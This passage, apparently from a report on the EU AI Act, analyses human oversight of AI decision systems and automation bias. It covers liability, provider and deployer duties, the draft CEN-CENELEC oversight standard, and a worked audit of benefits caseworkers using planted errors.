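For now, courts will probably rely on expert testimony. A behavioural psychologist could examine what an office told its caseworkers about automation bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. The Court of Justice of the European Union does little fact-finding of its own. In past cases involving uncertain science, it considered the experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions. Testimony from a university psychologist might therefore carry more weight than testimony from one employed by the software company.

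Such an expert can show that working conditions made automation bias likely, but time stamps can mislead, and people can still make bad decisions under good conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier call expert testimony the only viable method of proof for now. That is plausible when a dispute starts after the harm and nobody has tested the overseers. If the office had already planted errors among its caseworkers' files, the expert would have a measured detection rate to interpret.

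EU lawmakers have given people seeking compensation little help with this problem. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. Even that proposal appeared not to apply when a human overseer came between the AI's output and the damage, according to Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that this gave companies an incentive to say a human was involved without explaining what the person did. They also call the burden of proving causation a huge obstacle for claimants.

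### The provider's duty and the deployer's workplace

The AI Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to the EU's tradition of product safety law, which focuses on the company that supplies a product. But the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. Even tiredness and conscientiousness, which vary from person to person, depend partly on the hours the deployer sets and the people it hires.

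This mismatch lets each organisation blame the other. The software company can produce a manual with a clear warning, and the office can produce training certificates and say that the screen encouraged its caseworkers to click "accept". Laux and Ruschemeier concede that it is unclear how to separate a breach of Article 14(4)(b) from a breach of Article 26(2). Data protection law doesn't settle the matter either. They consider whether the two organisations might share responsibility as joint controllers of the personal data, but conclude that a company that only supplies the system usually has no influence over how the office processes the data.

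If a provider protects itself legally by making users doubt the system, caseworkers will reject some correct recommendations, which harms the office and its applicants rather than the provider.

Another gap is that Article 14 doesn't apply to systems exempted from the high-risk class under Article 6(3). Providers assess for themselves whether a system qualifies, and no authority reviews the assessment beforehand. One ground for exemption covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system whatever its provider intended. They suggest requiring providers to address automation bias in the self-assessment.

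### Proof before adoption

Green (2021) would put the burden of proof on any government agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Until it did, the oversight would be presumed ineffective. If no evidence existed, the agency would have to run experiments with people using the algorithm. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval, and would then have to keep monitoring how staff overrode it.

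This order makes sense because the agency chooses the software, sets the caseload and holds the logs, while a rejected applicant sees only a letter. Experiments also give little reason to presume that oversight works. In the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. If caseworkers can't catch the software's errors, the office should find this out before it has decided 12,000 applications.

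The AI Act requires the benefits office to describe its oversight measures in its fundamental rights impact assessment and notify the regulator of the results, but the office needn't test the measures or wait for approval. Laux thought that reading a duty to test oversight into the Commission's original proposal for the Act would go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier later argued, however, that providers must assess whether their measures against automation bias work.

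Laux agrees with much of Green's proposal where people can agree on what to measure, such as deaths and injuries. Fundamental rights are harder because an agency could choose a definition of unfairness that lets it report that its overseers catch 90% of unfair outputs. A written justification may then create a false impression of certainty. An experiment before adoption also can't predict how caseworkers will behave two years later with a backlog, so the monitoring afterwards is essential. The proposal is for government, where the public has a claim to approve the software, and private employers have no equivalent procedure.

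### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Laux assumes that some overseers will lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and looks for institutions that limit the damage. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that citizens have better reasons to trust a government if elections, courts and limited terms of office protect them from officials who abuse that trust.

Laux distinguishes between people who can influence the initial decision, such as the caseworkers, and people who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Six principles follow, some of which apply only to the auditors and appeal bodies:

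- Justification: the office shows that its overseers are competent for their particular tasks.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so they have less reason to please a client who might hire them again.
- Collective decisions: several people decide, which limits the harm one careless or corrupt person can do.
- Limited competence of institutions: no single oversight body gains too much power, and such bodies can check one another.
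- Justiciability and accountability: people affected by a decision can appeal or complain.
- Transparency: the office publishes how its oversight works and how its overseers perform in tests.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates every two years is harder to capture but may leave just after learning how the benefits software fails. Collective decisions don't always improve accuracy. The Act requires two people for remote biometric identification, but Laux notes that two are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments. If lawmakers wanted accuracy, they should have required a third person.

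Laux also wants standards under the AI Act to require disclosure of information on overseers' performance. This would let the public compare offices that now publish nothing, but it would also reward offices that plant easy errors in their tests, unless regulators supplied common test cases.

### How much testing to require

In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments. An auditor would begin with a checklist and test the overseers if the answers were not clear enough. This would spare most organisations the expense of an experiment and let specialists concentrate on the doubtful cases. Where single studies don't give reliable answers, regulators could draw on meta-analyses.

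The weakness of this proposal is that an office with complete documents would give clear answers and so avoid testing, however poor its oversight. A regulator could fix this by also testing a random sample of the organisations that pass, and any whose logs contain suspicious patterns.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the state of research on automation bias and, ideally, on how people work with AI in general. Laws often refer to the state of technology like this. The legal benchmark would then change as researchers learned more, without an amendment to the Act. A fixed list of remedies from 2020 would probably not have covered language models that repeat a physician's own diagnosis, a behaviour Everett and colleagues observed later.

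Such a clause can't be more definite than the research behind it. Experiments in which people decide before seeing the AI's output have had mixed results, so a provider could cite whichever one suited its product. An independent body could reduce this problem by publishing an agreed summary of the research each year. Laux and Ruschemeier think that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper.

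Small firms have a serious case against heavy testing. Suppose a company with three recruiters receives 500 applications a year, and its software makes errors on 1% of them. Testing each recruiter on 90 files, at ten minutes a file, would take 45 hours. If training after the test raised their detection rate from 60% to 80%, the company would correct one more error a year. Langer and colleagues share part of this concern and warn against placing an "undue burden" on providers and deployers. But unclear standards may also hurt small businesses, so having no test isn't necessarily the cheapest option.

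But if 2,000 such companies use the same software, it makes 10,000 errors a year, and the provider can test its interface with recruiters from a few dozen of them. The provider is best placed to prove that trained people can catch its system's errors, and the deployer to prove that its own staff have the training, time and freedom to do so. Regulators could then require tests in live use only from deployers that make many decisions or very serious ones.

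### The draft European standard on human oversight

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard that could settle some of these questions. They first planned to cover human oversight in the same document as logging and transparency, according to a record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2025). By March 2026, they had moved human oversight and transparency to a new Part 3. The draft released for comment that summer, prEN 18229-3, covers only human oversight. The British version, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July. In Germany, the consultation on the CEN-CENELEC draft ran until 7 October.

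The CEN-CENELEC draft appears to cover many of the problems an auditor would look for, judging by its contents list, which the German standards institute DIN has published.

| Subject in the contents list | Why it matters to an auditor | What the heading leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible | The system may act faster than the overseer | How much time is enough |
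| Overload and conflict | Overseers with too many files may stop checking them | Whether there is a maximum workload |
| Oversight measures for the deployer to carry out | The provider may leave difficult tasks to the deployer | How the provider establishes that the deployer can do them |
| Awareness of automation bias, and testing for it | Testing could go beyond a warning in the manual | Who takes the test, how many errors it contains and what counts as a pass |
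| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition | These match the powers in Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | How quickly each function must take effect |
| Independence and competency of people who review biometric matches | A second reviewer may copy the first | Whether reviewers have to pass a test |

The clause on testing for automation bias and the next clause, on interpreting outputs, both start on page 21. The testing clause must therefore be shorter than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure. The headings don't show whether it is an obligation or only a recommendation, because standards normally mark the difference with "shall" or "should" in the text. They also don't show whether a test has to count false overrides and omission errors, or whether the draft refers to the state of research.

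The draft seems to reproduce the mismatch between providers and deployers. CEN-CENELEC says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. One clause covers the measures a provider can leave to the deployer, but the draft isn't primarily a guide for the benefits office.

No results of the consultation were public by early December 2026. Part 3 may also go through a faster procedure that lets some AI standards skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC calls this procedure exceptional and temporary, and plans to start work on the next version of each standard as soon as it is published.

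Publication alone would not change anyone's legal position, because the presumption of conformity begins only when the EU's Official Journal cites a standard. iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) explains this for another standard in the series. Before the citation, the Commission must verify that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

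If the Official Journal cites the standard, a software company that follows it will not have to prove separately that it has complied with the parts of Article 14 that the standard covers. A regulator who disagrees will have to show that the system fails the legal requirement, for example with results from several offices where caseworkers missed most planted errors. An annex to the draft matches its clauses to the AI Act, but the contents list doesn't show which paragraphs of the Act it covers. Under Article 40 of the Act, the presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. Buying software that meets the standard therefore doesn't prove that the benefits office has assigned competent caseworkers.

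An auditor will also need to read the standard alongside others, such as those on logging and risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) describes a technical report that will explain how these standards relate to each other.

An international document, ISO/IEC 42105, may be more useful to deployers. The draft, which reached the consultation stage on 24 November 2025, offers all types of organisation guidance on human control and monitoring of AI (ISS's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025)). The German consultation closed on 16 February 2026 (DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025)). An office could use the final version to plan its oversight, but following international guidance doesn't create a presumption of conformity with EU law.

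### Auditing the benefits office

Neither the Act nor any finished standard sets a pass mark, so the benefits office has to choose its own before testing begins and explain the choice. The table sets out an audit for each of the three objectives, using illustrative figures.

| | Competence | Authority to override | Protection against automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Caseworkers can't recognise a wrong recommendation | They recognise it but can't change it, or fear the consequences | They could recognise and change it but have stopped checking |
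| Documents | Each caseworker's answers in a test on the current software version | Job descriptions, system permissions and appraisal criteria | Caseload plan, the rule on recording a view first, and the provider's test results |
| Inspection | Caseworkers explain the software's known weaknesses using a real file | Auditor follows an override through to the payment, tries the stop function and interviews staff | Auditor watches ordinary work and tries to enter a full stop as a "view" |
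| Log check | Errors found when experienced staff recheck a sample of files | Overrides that never took effect, or that stopped after a staff meeting | Very fast approvals and attachments that nobody opened |
| Planted-error test | Announced test with practice files | Wrong refusals from one postcode, to see whether anyone halts the system | Hidden errors in the ordinary queue |
| Pass mark | Each person overrides at least 8 of 10 wrong recommendations and at most 2 of 15 right ones, and finds 4 of 5 unflagged problems | Every test override takes effect before the letter goes out, someone halts the system the same day, and there is no evidence of penalties | Together, caseworkers override at least 70% of wrong recommendations and at most 5% of right ones, and find 70% of unflagged problems |
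| What a conflict means | Certificates but poor test answers: the course didn't teach the software's errors | A working button but abandoned objections: look for pressure from managers or lack of time | Good announced test but poor hidden test: caseworkers can find errors but don't look for them |

The pass mark for the hidden test is a detection rate 14 times the false-override rate. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, review starts to help at a ratio of nine, so the pass mark leaves a comfortable margin. The office could justify a stricter mark for wrong refusals because they may leave people homeless.

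The auditors should start with the checks that take the least effort. If no user account at the office can halt the system, they don't need an experiment to conclude that oversight is incomplete.

Suppose that the override function works and all 14 caseworkers have up-to-date training records and passed the announced test, in which they overrode 88% of the wrong recommendations. According to the logs, caseworkers overrode 5% of recommendations over six months. Experienced staff recheck a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations and find that the software was wrong in about 10% of them, so caseworkers can have corrected at most about half of its errors.

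The auditors then hide fictional files in the ordinary queue. Each caseworker receives four files with wrong recommendations, 12 with right ones and two with an unflagged problem. Reviewing them takes each caseworker about three hours. Together, the caseworkers override 22 of the 56 wrong recommendations (39%) and two of the 168 right ones (1%). They find seven of the 28 unflagged problems (25%).

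At these rates, review would still reduce the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 recommendations from 100 to just over 70. But a detection rate of 39% is far below the pass mark, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even allowing for similarity among each caseworker's results. The hidden test's result is also consistent with the logs, which imply a detection rate of at most 50%. If caseworkers had caught 90% of the hidden errors, the auditors would have had to suspect that the planted files were too easy or that caseworkers had recognised them.

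The difference between 88% and 39% suggests that another course on benefits law would help little. To find the cause, the auditors look at the 34 wrong recommendations that caseworkers accepted. In 25 of these files, the caseworker had typed a brief view without opening the payslips or the bank statement, which points to a lack of attention. In the other nine, the caseworker had written "grant" but signed a refusal after seeing the recommendation.

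Those nine decisions are harder to interpret, because the software may have persuaded the caseworkers, or they may have been afraid to disagree with it. In interviews, the caseworkers responsible for six of the nine describe a team leader who questions every override, and the team leader's emails confirm this. The office therefore passes on competence but fails on authority and protection against automation bias, which an average score for all three would have hidden.

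Other conflicts in the evidence call for different conclusions. If caseworkers did well in the hidden test but had no training records, the regulator could reasonably give the office time to fix its records, because the current staff can do the job but nobody knows whether the next recruit will be able to. If managers said that caseworkers had plenty of time but the logs showed 20-second approvals, the auditors should first check whether caseworkers had read the files earlier. Logs are better evidence than interviews of how long caseworkers spent, though interviews are better evidence of the pressure they were under.

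The auditors still have to establish whether the office or the software company should fix the caseworkers' lack of attention. They could halve one team's caseload for a month and repeat the hidden test with new files. A large improvement would point to workload, which the office controls. Testing one team gives only a rough answer, so the auditors should also compare the office with five other cities that use the software and give caseworkers lighter workloads. The software company has to explain its screen design if caseworkers there accept the same wrong recommendations, while the benefits office has to explain its working conditions if they catch most of them.
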